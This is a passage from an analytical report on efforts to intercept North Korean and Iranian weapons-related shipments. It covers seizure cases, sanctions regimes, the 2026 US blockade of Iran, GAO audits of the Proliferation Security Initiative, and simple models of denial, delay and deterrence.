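In April 2018, Indonesia detained the Wise Honest, one of North Korea's largest bulk carriers, with about 25,000 tons of North Korean coal on board. The Security Council had banned all North Korean coal exports eight months earlier. Indonesia prosecuted the captain under its own maritime law.

In May 2019 federal prosecutors in New York filed a civil forfeiture complaint (a lawsuit against property rather than a person) against the ship. They argued that its operators had broken American sanctions by paying for its maintenance and equipment in dollars, through US banks that did not know who the customer was. Indonesia had already let the Americans take the ship, and a judge ordered its forfeiture that October.

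The prosecutors avoided the law of the sea entirely by relying on where the money had gone and on Indonesia's willingness to hand over the ship. North Korea also lost the vessel, which is harder to replace than a cargo of coal.

### What the six cases have in common

In the Bangkok, Jie Shun and Wise Honest cases, the government that physically stopped the shipment had not endorsed the PSI at the time. The one operation that used a PSI boarding agreement ended without a search. American intelligence and a suitable port mattered more than the PSI, and after 2006 so did UN sanctions, which gave governments a legal duty to act and a respectable reason to do it. The public record shows a clear role for the PSI only in the case of the Light, though it may have helped elsewhere in ways that the record does not show, such as through contacts between officials.

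### Weapons went out by sea, but parts came in through China

Most of these cargoes were leaving North Korea. The Chong Chon Gang was carrying its cargo there, but only so that North Korea could overhaul it for a paying customer. Seizures of nuclear or missile goods were much rarer. By 2010 no state had reported one to the sanctions committee, and the Panel could not tell whether none had taken place or states were unwilling to disclose them.

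A few more seizures of North Korean exports followed. In May 2012 South Korea seized a Syria-bound shipment of graphite cylinders for missiles, and that August Japan took five aluminium alloy rods with nuclear uses off a container ship. The rods had come through Dalian, and China later said that their declared destination was Myanmar.

The best evidence about North Korea's imports comes from rocket wreckage. In December 2012 South Korea recovered debris from an Unha-3 rocket, and the UN Panel of Experts identified 14 types of foreign component in it, including British pressure transmitters, Swiss power converters, American microchips and a Chinese camera. Almost all were ordinary commercial goods that were not on any UN list of prohibited items. Every manufacturer that replied said it had not sold the components to North Korea.

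The Panel could trace only the pressure transmitters. A company in Taiwan had bought them in 2006 and 2010. When North Korea launched another rocket in February 2016, the debris contained the same model. This time the manufacturer's distributor in China had sold them to one Beijing company, which had sold them to another. Nothing about these parts was suspicious until they were already in Beijing. The second company said it had resold them in an electronics market and could not identify the buyer.

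Trucks from the Chinese border city of Dandong cross a river directly into North Korea, so no PSI state gets a chance to stop them. China could inspect the trucks, but they carry a great deal of legal trade. It supplied about half of North Korea's recorded imports in 2008. The goods can also be very cheap. One North Korean network bought parts in China and Hong Kong and had them sent to Beijing or Dandong. It built military radios containing five electronic cards worth about $15 in total, and the radios sold for about $8,000 each.

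One country's refusal to sell did not necessarily keep goods out of North Korea. In 2013 Switzerland changed its rules on luxury goods to block the sale of ski lifts for a new North Korean resort, but by August a Chinese company had the contract.

### How North Korea adapted

North Korea changed its methods after most of the well-publicised seizures. When the Security Council blacklisted its main arms dealer in 2009, another company took over much of the business and soon handled about half of the country's arms exports.

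Ships changed identity in much the same way. Two months after the Light turned back, its owners moved it from Belize's register to that of Sierra Leone, which has no boarding agreement with the United States. In August 2011 they renamed it Victory 3 and gave it a new operator, whose directors all used the old operator's address. Five years later, the man holding the Jie Shun's safety papers was using the email address of the Light's old operator. North Korean ships often belonged to companies with only one or two vessels, so freezing one company's assets did little damage to the rest of the fleet.

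The UN Panel of Experts counted only eight North Korean cargo vessels under flags of convenience in 2013. Five of them flew the flags of Belize, Mongolia and Panama, whose boarding agreements gave the US Navy a way to request permission to board. Most of the government's fleet flew North Korea's own flag, which protected it from being boarded on the high seas. The Panel also worried about ships that North Korea secretly controlled, because the registers showed no North Korean flag or owner for them.

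North Korea moved some goods to aircraft. The UN's *Report of the Panel of Experts on North Korea* (2011) describes how Air Koryo, the national airline, used ordinary passenger flights to carry dual-use items that could pass a routine inspection. The cargo would then transfer to another scheduled flight at a foreign airport. In July 2016 a state intercepted 45 boxes of North Korean military radio equipment that had left China by air for Eritrea. The shipper was a Beijing trading company.

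North Korea also sent weapons abroad as kits for assembly, sometimes with its own technicians. Many more technicians serviced old Soviet equipment in customers' countries, and that work might involve no illegal cargo to find.

In early 2014, the UN Panel of Experts had 14 interdictions on record, 12 of them at sea. The Panel warned that this share might not reflect the real pattern of the trade, and thought that North Korea's layered methods might have reduced the number of interdictions. A year later, its *Report of the Panel of Experts on North Korea* recorded no new interdictions and "widespread evidence of resilience and adaptation". Seizures can fall because smugglers have given up or because they have improved, and the Panel saw no sign that North Korea's had given up.

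### Transfers at sea and the limits of naval monitoring

In 2017 the Security Council capped North Korea's imports of refined oil and banned ships from transferring goods to or from North Korean vessels at sea. North Korea responded with more such transfers. A foreign tanker would meet a North Korean one in open water, often at night with their identification systems off, and pump its cargo across. Because the foreign tanker never entered a North Korean port, its record showed no sign of the delivery. North Korea also exported coal this way, moving it from its own ships to foreign ones at sea.

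From 2018 the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, New Zealand and Britain sent ships and patrol aircraft to watch for these transfers at sea, and coordinated the work from Japan. Crews photographed the transfers, identified ships that had painted over their names, and passed the evidence to the UN. That evidence could get a tanker blacklisted or help a port state catch it later. South Korea had already held one tanker in port in November 2017, the Hong Kong-registered Lighthouse Winmore, for transferring about 600 tons of oil to a North Korean ship the month before.

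The patrols could do little to stop a transfer in progress. They needed the flag state's consent to board, which North Korea would never give, and many of the transfers moved into Chinese territorial waters, where foreign warships had no right to intervene. Monitoring made the trade slower and more expensive for its operators but could not stop it.

Closing the sea would mean a blockade, and North Korea has threatened war over one. Alongside the Jeju meeting in May 2023, PSI states held an exercise, which bad weather reduced to a search of a mock suspect ship in port. North Korea's vice foreign minister, Kim Son-kyung, said his country's armed forces would regard any hostile blockade, or even a slight infringement of its sovereignty, as a declaration of war, according to the Asia Business Daily. North Korea had made a similar threat over South Korea's endorsement of the PSI and had not carried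 it out. But by 2023 it had nuclear weapons and missiles to deliver them, and even in 2011 the Americans had been cautious about the Light.

### The end of the Panel and the trade with Russia

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate, which expired on 30 April. The Panel had published 20 reports and begun to investigate arms shipments from North Korea to Russia.

That October, 11 states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. They were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. The team's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), describes a trade far larger than anything the Panel had seen. North Korea had sent Russia more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related goods since September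 2023. In 2024, it supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles, and Russian-flagged ships delivered up to nine million rounds of ammunition in 49 shipments. Trains then carried the ammunition across Russia to depots near Ukraine.

The Chong Chon Gang, the record seizure of 2013, had 25 containers.

The figures come from an unnamed member of the team, and all 11 members oppose Russia's war. The Open Source Centre, a research group that uses public information, gives a lower estimate of 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025, though it counted fewer types of ammunition. The trade itself is not in serious doubt. UN experts who examined a missile that hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv found that it was North Korean, and in April 2025 Russia and North Korea acknowledged that North Korean troops were fighting for Russia.

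Interdiction could not stop these shipments. The ships flew the buyer's flag and sailed directly from North Korean ports to the Russian Far East, so there was no third country to alert and no flag state likely to agree to a boarding. Russia had once sat in the PSI's expert group and had voted for the sanctions it was now breaking. It was also sending weapons to North Korea, including air-defence equipment, some of it in its own cargo aircraft, and supplying far more refined oil than the UN cap allowed.

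The team's second report, from October 2025, covers cryptocurrency theft and payments, which involve no ships. North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, most of it from a single cryptocurrency exchange, and North Korea used cryptocurrency to trade in arms and raw materials, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) records that in January 2026 the US State Department raised the total for 2025 to more than $2 billion. That is about 20 times the $100 million a year that experts had given the old Panel as a minimum estimate of arms sales.

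By August 2026 the team had published only those two reports. North Korea calls its work "illegal", according to The Standard's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*. More awkwardly, some members of the Security Council seem to think the team lacks the authority of a body the Council itself created, as Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes. The old Panel included Russian and Chinese experts, which made its findings harder to dismiss. But the Panel was easy to end because its mandate needed a vote, whereas Russia cannot veto the new team.

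### The arsenal

When the PSI began in 2003, North Korea had never tested a nuclear weapon. Between 2006 and 2017, it tested six and fired more than 120 ballistic missiles. The UN's *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* acknowledged as early as 2011 that sanctions had clearly not stopped the nuclear programme.

In April 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that North Korea had "a few dozen" warheads and described "very serious" advances, including what was probably a new uranium enrichment plant. In June North Korea displayed a new facility for making nuclear material, which South Korea also judged to be an enrichment plant.

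North Korea's missile programme might have grown faster if the country had sold every cargo it tried to ship. The seizures cost it at least tens of millions of dollars, and some customers may have decided that buying from it was too much trouble. But governments mostly seized conventional weapons that North Korea was exporting, while it obtained the parts for its own missiles through electronics markets in Beijing.

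## The record against Iranian procurement

Iran also bought weapons parts from ordinary commercial suppliers through trading companies, and it could disguise these purchases more easily than North Korea could. Iran has a large container port at Bandar Abbas, land borders with seven countries, and an oil industry that gives it a believable reason to import pumps, pipes and valves.

### What Iran bought, and how

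Carbon fibre was one of the most important items. Iran's first centrifuges had aluminium rotors, but its faster models need carbon fibre, which Iran struggled to make well enough. The same material is also used in rocket casings, aircraft parts and bicycles.

In 2013 a court in Hamburg convicted four men of helping to supply valves to Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons. The group shipped 92 valves from Germany and arranged for 856 more from India, using companies in Turkey and Azerbaijan to hide the real customer.

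Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, sent Iran more than 1,000 American pressure transducers, which measure gas pressure in a centrifuge plant. His associates obtained US export licences by naming Chinese front companies as the buyers. An American court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2016, about five years after the last delivery.

Iran's drones used commercial microchips, many from American companies. Dealers in Dubai, Hong Kong and elsewhere can buy such parts from a distributor and resell them several times before they reach Iran. The buying continued, and in October 2025 the United States sanctioned 44 people and organisations, saying that some had sought dual-use technology and expertise for nuclear weapons, according to Iran Watch's *Supporting Snapback of UN Sanctions on Iran with Additional Sanctions* (2025).

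Missile propellant required much larger shipments. Press reports in January 2025 described an Iranian purchase of about 1,000 tonnes of sodium perchlorate from China. Based on molecular weights, that amount can be converted into at most 960 tonnes of ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen in solid rocket propellant and makes up about 70% of it. This is enough for roughly 1,370 tonnes of propellant, or around 260 medium-range missiles. Two Iranian ships were to carry the cargo directly from China, and nobody stopped it, although the reports appeared before the first ship had reached Iran.

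### Why the parts are hard to spot

A customs officer who opens a crate of missiles knows what they are. Carbon fibre arrives as black thread on a spool, and whether it needs a licence can depend on its strength. One test on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, uses the length of fibre that could hang freely before it snapped under its own weight:

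*L* = *σ* / (*ρg*)

Here *σ* is the fibre's tensile strength, *ρ* its density and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The fibre is on the list if *L* is at least 235 kilometres. A fibre with a strength of 4.9 billion pascals and a density of 1,800 kilograms per cubic metre has an *L* of about 277 kilometres, so it is covered. The officer needs the manufacturer's data or a laboratory to work out *L*.

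Even then, the officer may learn only that the goods are sensitive, and a factory in Dubai may have a legitimate use for them. The false detail is usually the customer's name, which a scanner cannot check.

Random searches don't help much either. Suppose that 10 containers in a million hold weapons parts, and that a screening system flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag nine containers that hold weapons parts and about 10,000 harmless ones. Officials could narrow the search with a tip that identifies the container, but intelligence agencies are more likely to have a source inside a factory like Khan's in Malaysia than one watching every small order.

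### The documented stops

In July 2006 Robert Joseph, who had succeeded Bolton as under secretary of state, said that PSI cooperation had blocked exports to Iran's missile programme and heavy-water equipment for its nuclear programme. He did not name the countries or ships involved. The Congressional Research Service notes that these interdictions might have happened without the PSI. The governments involved could not have relied on UN sanctions against Iran, which the Security Council did not impose until that December. They must have used national law or persuaded the exporters to cancel.

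More is known about some later cases.

| Case | Cargo and route | Who acted, and on what legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Monchegorsk, early 2009 | Munitions materials, from Iran to Syria | Cyprus, as flag and port state, under UN sanctions on Iran |
| ANL Australia, mid-2009 | North Korean arms, to Iran | The UAE, in port, under UN sanctions on North Korea |
| Aluminium powder, 2010 | A rocket-fuel ingredient, from China to Iran | Singapore, in port, under its own law and UN sanctions |
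| Port Klang, March 2011 | Suspected weapons equipment, from China to Iran | Malaysia, in port, under its own law |
| Unflagged dhow, January 2024 | Missile parts, from Iran to Yemen's Houthi movement | The US Navy, which can board a ship without nationality |
| Unnamed ship, November 2025 | Dual-use military components, from China to Iran | US special forces; no published legal ground |

The two best-known cases, both from 2009, involved weapons or munitions rather than disguised dual-use parts. In one of them, the ship Monchegorsk was carrying munitions out of Iran. American sailors boarded it in the Red Sea, reportedly with the captain's agreement, and found the munitions, but let the ship sail on because they believed they had no authority to take the cargo. Cyprus, which had endorsed the PSI and signed a boarding agreement with the United States, then directed the ship to one of its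 ports and unloaded 98 containers.

Cooperating left Cyprus with the containers, which it stored in the open at a naval base for more than two years. In July 2011 they exploded, killing 13 people and wrecking the power station that supplied about half of the island's electricity. The Cypriot authorities were at fault for the bad storage, but a government that hears of this case will want to know who will take a cargo before it agrees to unload it.

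The shipments seized in Singapore and Malaysia were closer to the ordinary trade in parts. Singapore belonged to the PSI's expert group and Malaysia had not yet endorsed the PSI's principles, but both could open the containers in their own ports, as the UAE had done with the ANL Australia.

The November 2025 case is the most interesting for the PSI because American forces took dual-use goods from a ship at sea bound for Iran. Officials later told reporters that the team had boarded the ship several hundred miles from Sri Lanka and then let it continue, but they did not identify the ship or its flag state. If the flag state consented, the operation was close to what the PSI's founders had in mind. Unless that state consented or the ship was stateless, it is hard to see what law allowed the boarding.

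### Israel's seizures

Israel has stopped several ships carrying Iranian arms to its enemies. In November 2009 its navy took hundreds of tonnes of weapons off the Francop near Cyprus. In March 2014 commandos boarded the Panama-registered Klos C in the Red Sea and found long-range rockets among bags of cement. Israel said the rockets were for Gaza, but UN experts concluded that the arms came from Iran and were going to Sudan, in breach of the arms embargo.

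These operations achieved their aims, but they are weak evidence of how well a cooperative arrangement would work. Israel used its own intelligence and navy against weapons that it expected its enemies to fire at it, and it did not have to persuade a distant port state to act on another country's behalf.

### From sanctions to a licensing system

The Security Council's first sanctions, in resolution 1737 of December 2006, banned sales to Iran of listed nuclear and missile goods. Three months later, resolution 1747 banned Iranian arms exports, which gave Cyprus the legal ground for its 2009 seizure. Resolution 1929, adopted in June 2010 with Russia and China voting in favor, added the inspection and seizure rules and told states to refuse fuel to Iranian ships reasonably suspected of carrying banned goods. It also set up an expert panel like the one on North Korea.

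Resolution 2231 replaced this system after the nuclear deal of July 2015, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions. The old resolutions lapsed in January 2016, once inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps under the deal. After that, a country could sell Iran listed nuclear goods if the Security Council approved the sale through a procurement channel. The Council also had to approve sales of missile technology case by case. Resolution 1929 had ordered Iran not to work on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but Resolution 2231 only called upon it not to.

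The procurement channel gave Iran a legal way to buy what a civilian programme needed, so an order that avoided it looked more suspicious. But the inspection rules had lapsed and the expert panel had closed. Since 2016, most public evidence about Iran's purchases has come from court cases, sanctions announcements and leaks.

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. The missile restrictions still expired on schedule on 18 October 2023. Selling Iran a missile guidance system then no longer violated resolution 2231, but 47 PSI states promised the same day to keep stopping such goods.

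### Snapback

The deal's drafters expected disputes over Iran's compliance, and they designed snapback so that no permanent member of the Council could block it. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia could normally veto new sanctions on Iran, but under snapback it needed a resolution to stop the old ones from returning, and France, Britain or the United States could veto that resolution.

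France, Germany and Britain started the snapback process on 28 August 2025. A draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September. The six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, according to the FCDO's *G7 Foreign Ministers Statement on Iran Sanctions Snapback* (2025). They ban arms sales to and from Iran. Iran Watch records that they also authorize the seizure of prohibited cargo.

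Russia and China reject all of this. At a Security Council meeting in July 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, Russia said that the Europeans had no right to trigger snapback and that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025. It also blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal and Europe's failure to keep its side of the deal. Britain and France replied that the snapback process had finished three weeks before the expiry date, so the resolution remained in force.

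The resolution's text supports the Europeans' position, since it let a participant start the process and set out what would happen if the Council failed to act. Russia's complaint about the Europeans' conduct is more serious, because a party that has not kept an agreement has a weaker claim to enforce it. No court is likely to settle the matter, so each government will follow its own reading.

China's reading of the sanctions matters most for interdiction. In October 2025, press reports citing European intelligence sources described new shipments from China totalling 2,000 tonnes of sodium perchlorate. The restored UN sanctions name ammonium perchlorate but not sodium perchlorate, from which it is made. A Western government could argue that the general ban on aiding Iran's missile programme covers both, but China would answer that the UN sanctions are not in force.

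The dispute also affects the evidence. Russia objected to UN staff restoring the sanctions committee's website and trying to form its group of experts. In July Russia forced a vote on whether the Council could discuss the subject, and lost by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Panama and Liberia, which have the two largest ship registries, voted with the majority. The vote concerned only the agenda and did not commit them to let anyone board their ships, but it was encouraging for the Americans.

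The UAE had also changed its position. It did not sign the PSI's statement on Iran in 2023, but in June it joined seven other governments in urging every UN member to apply the restored sanctions fully, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). Dubai's dealers are among those that Iranian buyers have used most.

The UN's political affairs chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the July meeting that the International Atomic Energy Agency had lost track of Iran's stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows and did not expect to recover the missing knowledge. France put Iran's highly enriched uranium at more than 400 kilograms, enough for about ten nuclear devices.

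### War and blockade

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. Five days later the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. It lifted the blockade in June, when the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and reimposed it on 14 July, after Trump declared the ceasefire over.

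A government that uses the PSI's methods has to suspect a particular cargo, and then find a port state with a suitable law or a flag state that agrees to a search. In a blockade, by contrast, the law of naval warfare allows a navy to stop any ship heading to or from the closed coast, whatever its cargo or flag, without the flag state's permission. The navy can capture a ship that tries to get through and, after a warning, fire on one that resists.

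Under Panama's boarding agreement with the United States, American officials who suspect a Panamanian ship of carrying weapons materials ask Panama before boarding it. But on 11 August 2026 an American helicopter fired two missiles into the engine room of the Panama-flagged Vela Nova as it sailed towards an Iranian port, according to Xinhua's *U.S. forces disable ship accused of breaching Iran blockade* (2026).

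A blockading state must announce the blockade, enforce it effectively and apply it to the ships of every country. It may not set out to starve civilians, and it must let medical supplies through, though it can search them first. A blockade is also an act of war, so its legality depends partly on whether the state had the right to use force. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the blockade of another state's ports.

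Iran disputes the legality of the blockade and of a seizure on 19 April, when American forces took the Iranian-flagged container ship Touska in the Gulf of Oman. Xinhua's *Iran to pursue U.S. seizure of commercial ship during truce* (2026) reports that the head of Iran's state shipping line called the seizure a war crime and a breach of the truce, and said the ship had been carrying medicines. He also said that any naval blockade violates international law, but that claim is too broad. In wartime a navy may generally capture an enemy merchant ship whatever its cargo. A ceasefire can restrict that right, so his argument about the truce is stronger, though much depends on what the two sides had agreed.

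### The Davina and the tankers

The United States also boarded Iran-linked ships far from the blockaded coast. On the night of 4 to 5 June, its forces boarded the oil tanker Davina in the Indian Ocean. The boarding was one of a series, which *U.S. Boards Sanctioned Tanker as Iran Maritime Blockade Expands Into Indian Ocean* (Schuler, 2026) presents as a widening of the blockade.

The American military described the Davina as stateless and the operation as a "right-of-visit boarding", according to AFP's *US forces board sanctioned tanker in Indian Ocean*. The right of visit is a peacetime power to check a ship without nationality, so the Americans could have used it even if there had been no war. The US Treasury had sanctioned the tanker in 2024 for taking Iranian oil to China. Those sanctions gave the navy no right to board it on the high seas, but sanctions can help indirectly, because registries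 often remove sanctioned ships and leave them without a flag.

The right of visit under the law of the sea does not settle what happens to a ship's oil. In September 2026, two Iran-linked supertankers that American forces had intercepted early in the war were heading to the United States, where the authorities planned to seize both the ships and their crude, according to Bloomberg's *Seized Iranian Oil Tankers Head Toward U.S. With $600 Million Cargo* (2026). American courts can decide what happens to them, as with the Wise Honest.

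On 18 November the US military extended the blockade to ships that take on Iranian cargo at sea, even if they have never been near Iran. MarineLink's *US Cracks Down on Iran Oil Blockade, Threatening Action* (2026) reports the military's warning that these ships might be "stopped, boarded, diverted, captured" or sent to the port the cargo came from. The allied patrols off North Korea could do little more than photograph such transfers.

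### Where things stood in December 2026

By late November the US military had turned back 158 merchant ships since July and disabled at least six, according to MPR News' *U.S. military says it disabled another ship* (2026). An aircraft struck the latest, the Palau-flagged Pacific Archer, in the Gulf of Oman on 26 November, but nobody on board was hurt. In June an American strike on the tanker Settebello had killed three Indian sailors, and the head of the UN's shipping agency condemned it.

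The blockade has badly damaged Iran's oil trade. MarineLink reports that crude exports had been near a standstill for months, although some liquefied gas and jet fuel still got out. The blockade's effect on weapons procurement is harder to judge, because the military's ship totals do not show whether any of the ships carried carbon fibre or missile parts.

Many of those goods would fit in a truck or an aircraft. *Expanding on naval blockade, US military looks to restrict Iranian land commerce* (Stewart, 2026) reported that on 7 November the US military announced a task force to help stop weapons and sanctioned materials from crossing Iran's land borders and the Caspian Sea. The US navy cannot reach the Caspian, and Russia is on the other side of it. On land, customs officers in neighbouring countries would have to open the trucks, so the United States again needs other governments to cooperate.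 Six of Iran's seven land neighbours, all but Pakistan, have endorsed the PSI, though one of the six is Afghanistan, which is under the Taliban.

The blockade was still in force in early December, and *Iran Shipping Update* (2026), by UANI, an American group that campaigns against Iran's nuclear programme, found Iran-linked tankers and cargo ships still operating in other regions. An adviser to Iran's supreme leader had promised, without explaining how, to break the blockade and keep the Strait of Hormuz closed, according to Reuters' *US disables ship trying to leave Iran* (2026).

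## How much interdiction achieves

American officials used to publish totals of the PSI's interdictions. Like the count of ships turned back from Iran, these totals are a poor guide to the PSI's effect on weapons programmes.

### The official totals

On 31 May 2005, the PSI's second anniversary, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice credited it with 11 interdictions in the previous nine months. Two were of deliveries to North Korea, according to Valencia (2011) in *Interdiction*, a critical review of the policy. The Congressional Research Service records two later figures from Robert Joseph, the under secretary of state. In June 2006 he said that PSI partners had worked together about two dozen times in the year to April 2006 to keep goods from weapons programmes. In July he said the PSI had helped to interdict more than 30 shipments. Durkalec gives a total of about 50 by April 2009.

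The total number of interdictions rose from just over 30 in July 2006 to about 50 in April 2009, or roughly seven a year. The rate seems to have fallen by about 70% from the earlier two dozen a year. The PSI may have deterred traffickers, traffickers may have found better routes, or officials may have become stricter about what they counted.

The definition of a PSI interdiction could have been stricter. According to Durkalec, it can be anything from a naval boarding to a refused export licence. Valencia quotes an official who counted it as a success when "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". Refusing a licence is ordinary export control, which existed long before the PSI.

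The Congressional Research Service found that by 2018 officials seemed to feel less need to attribute operations to the PSI, and that PSI meetings focused on training and cooperation between agencies.

### What the totals leave out

Officials kept the details vague and published no list of cases, so outsiders cannot check the total for double counting or judge how much each cargo mattered. A crate of centrifuge rotors and a drum of a common industrial chemical would each add one to the total.

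Nobody knows how many shipments traffickers attempted, either. By stopping 30, the PSI's partners would have caught half the shipments if traffickers sent 60, but only 1% if they sent 3,000.

The totals also omit searches that found nothing. Valencia recalls the Yinhe, a Chinese ship that the United States accused in 1993 of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia, over China's protests, and found none. In August 2009 India detained and searched a North Korean ship, the Mu San, and found nothing illegal. The PSI did not exist in 1993 and India has never endorsed it, but participating states presumably make similar mistakes. Anyone judging the record fairly would weigh the harm from those mistakes against the successes.

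The hardest thing to find out is what would have happened without the PSI. If governments stopped 30 shipments and would have stopped 25 of them anyway, the PSI contributed five, but nobody can observe how many they would have stopped anyway. That number could be large, since the United States was already working with other countries on interdictions before 2003.

In December 2010 South Korea seized air cargo containing phosphor bronze wire mesh that could have helped Iran's nuclear programme. Durkalec suggests that the PSI may have contributed to the seizure, because South Korea was a participant and acted on intelligence. This is weak evidence, because about half the world's states were in the PSI by then.

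Even a well-known case can be hard to explain. The North Korean freighter Kang Nam 1 turned back on its way to Myanmar in 2009, and the head of the US Navy credited the new UN sanctions. Valencia reports two other theories. In one, an American official had persuaded Malaysia to block the payment, which was allegedly passing through a Malaysian bank, and Myanmar then told the ship to go home. In the other, the ship was a decoy that North Korea sent to embarrass the United States.

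Comparing seizures from one year to the next does not solve the problem. A fall was ambiguous in North Korea's case, and a rise can be too. It may reflect better intelligence or more trafficking rather than the PSI's work.

### What the auditors asked for

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, spent years asking for better evidence. It first examined the PSI in a classified report in September 2006, which GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2008) summarises. GAO found that the agencies had no indicators for measuring the results of their PSI work. It recommended that the State and Defense Departments develop indicators and a strategy for problems that kept recurring in interdictions. The departments rejected both recommendations. In August 2007 Congress put GAO's advice into a law, but in a nonbinding section that expressed its opinion.

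By November 2008 none of the agencies had any performance indicators. The State Department said it already measured progress by the number of endorsing states and ship-boarding agreements, and by the number and complexity of exercises. GAO objected that these measures are a poor guide to how well American agencies are working because they also depend on other governments' actions. They also measure activity rather than results, since an endorsing state may never stop a shipment. The Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Calls for Revamped PSI* reported signs of a dispute between the agencies and Congress over how to run the initiative.

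GAO's *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2012) found that American agencies had led or joined 22 PSI activities in three years but could not show what these had achieved. The FBI's goal was to take part in at least one exercise a year. The State Department had an indicator called "An Effective Global Network Countering WMD Proliferation-Related Trafficking", but kept changing the measures behind it. The department missed its 2009 target of 100 endorsing states and set no target for the next two years.

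Officials replied that they could not attribute interdictions to the PSI, and that a change in the number of interdictions could be good or bad news. They were right, though Rice and Joseph had used such numbers to promote the initiative. The State Department also refused to grade participants, because the PSI is voluntary and countries differ in what they can do. That is a reasonable diplomatic concern, but the department could have assessed its own training without ranking other countries.

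GAO suggested that an agency running a course on gaps in national law could record what it spent, how many officials attended, what they learned, and whether their countries later changed the law. These records would provide some evidence of whether the training worked, though they would not show how many shipments the PSI had stopped.

The agencies eventually complied on paper. GAO marked its 2008 recommendation to the law-enforcement agencies as implemented after officials produced two guidance documents, in 2010 and 2011, even though the 2012 audit found that the FBI and the customs agency still had no indicators for the PSI. GAO later closed its 2012 recommendations too. The Defense Department said it was writing a plan, due by the end of 2016, and would meanwhile use the PSI's programme for sharing tools and lessons, called Critical Capabilities and Practices, as a framework. The State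 Department pointed to the same programme but said performance measures were not possible. GAO accepted this because it had asked for measures only "where possible" and the department had at least considered them.

After a decade of audits, the State Department still had no measure of the PSI's results. Congress was also receiving less information, because it had ended the annual reports on the PSI in 2015.

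### Denial, delay and deterrence

An interdiction can permanently deny a buyer the goods, or only delay them and make them more expensive. The risk of interdiction may also deter people from trying. These effects differ greatly in value, and the official totals do not separate them.

Suppose a buyer orders carbon fibre in 20 consignments, and each has a 10% chance of being caught, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all 20 get through is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance that governments catch at least one is therefore:

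1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Officials have an 88% chance of intercepting at least one of the 20 consignments, which they can announce as a success. On average, though, 18 consignments arrive, or 90% of the goods. A buyer who needs 20 can order about 22 and treat the loss as a business expense.

Delay matters more if the 20 consignments contain different parts of one plant, which cannot run until it has them all. If replacing lost parts takes three months and the replacements face the same 10% risk, the buyer has a 12% chance of a complete set at the first attempt, 82% after one round of replacements and 98% after two. Catching one consignment in ten will typically delay the plant by three months.

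Now suppose the buyer needs a single machine, and the only supplier will not sell another if this one is seized. The chance of a seizure is only 10%, far below 88%, but a seizure ends the project. Better enforcement also achieves more here. If governments raise the chance of catching each consignment to 50%, they have an even chance of ending the project, whereas the carbon-fibre buyer could respond to the same improvement by ordering 40 consignments instead of 20.

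Buyers also learn from their losses. Suppose the carbon-fibre buyer sends the consignments one at a time and switches to a safer route after the first seizure, cutting the risk to 2% per consignment. Averaged over all possible outcomes, 11.2 of the 20 consignments leave after a first seizure. The expected loss is 0.88 consignments on the original route plus 0.22 (11.2 × 0.02) on the safer one, or about 1.1 instead of two.

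Governments can also learn from a seizure. If the ship's papers expose the buyer's network and the risk rises to 30%, the expected loss is 0.88 + (11.2 × 0.30), or about 4.2. Both sides learned in North Korea's case. Its ships changed names and flags after a scare, while the papers on the Chong Chon Gang exposed the company behind the voyage.

| The buyer's situation | Chance of at least one seizure | What arrives, on average |
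|---|---|---|
| 20 consignments of carbon fibre; the risk stays at 10% | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| The buyer reroutes after the first loss; the risk falls to 2% | 88% | 18.9 of 20 |
| The first seizure exposes the network; the risk rises to 30% | 88% | 15.8 of 20 |
| One irreplaceable machine; the risk is 10% | 10% | The machine arrives nine times in ten |

The examples assume that shipments succeed or fail independently. In practice, one informant may expose a series of shipments, as happened with Khan's factory in Malaysia. This makes runs of seizures more likely, but also runs of undetected deliveries when there is no informant.

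Evidence of delay is scarce. Valencia cites a press report that Iran postponed a missile test because the United Arab Emirates had detained North Korean navigation parts bound for Iran in 2009. If the report is right, the seizure caused a delay that totals of seizures do not show. But Iran still had its missile programme and could look for the parts elsewhere.

Deterrence depends on what the people involved stand to lose. A trader might earn $100,000 if a shipment arrives and lose $500,000 in goods, fines and future business if governments catch it. At a 10% risk of being caught, he can expect to make $40,000, so he sends it. At 20%, he can expect to lose $20,000, so he stays out of the trade. He breaks even at about 17%. Doubling the risk from 10% to 20% therefore stops all of his shipments and leaves officials with no seizures to report, just as if they had stopped looking.

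Deterrence should therefore work best on companies with a legitimate business to protect. When the United States sanctioned Iran's national shipping line in 2008, it hoped insurers would avoid the company. But a government that badly wants a nuclear weapon will accept much higher risks and can offer its suppliers more money.

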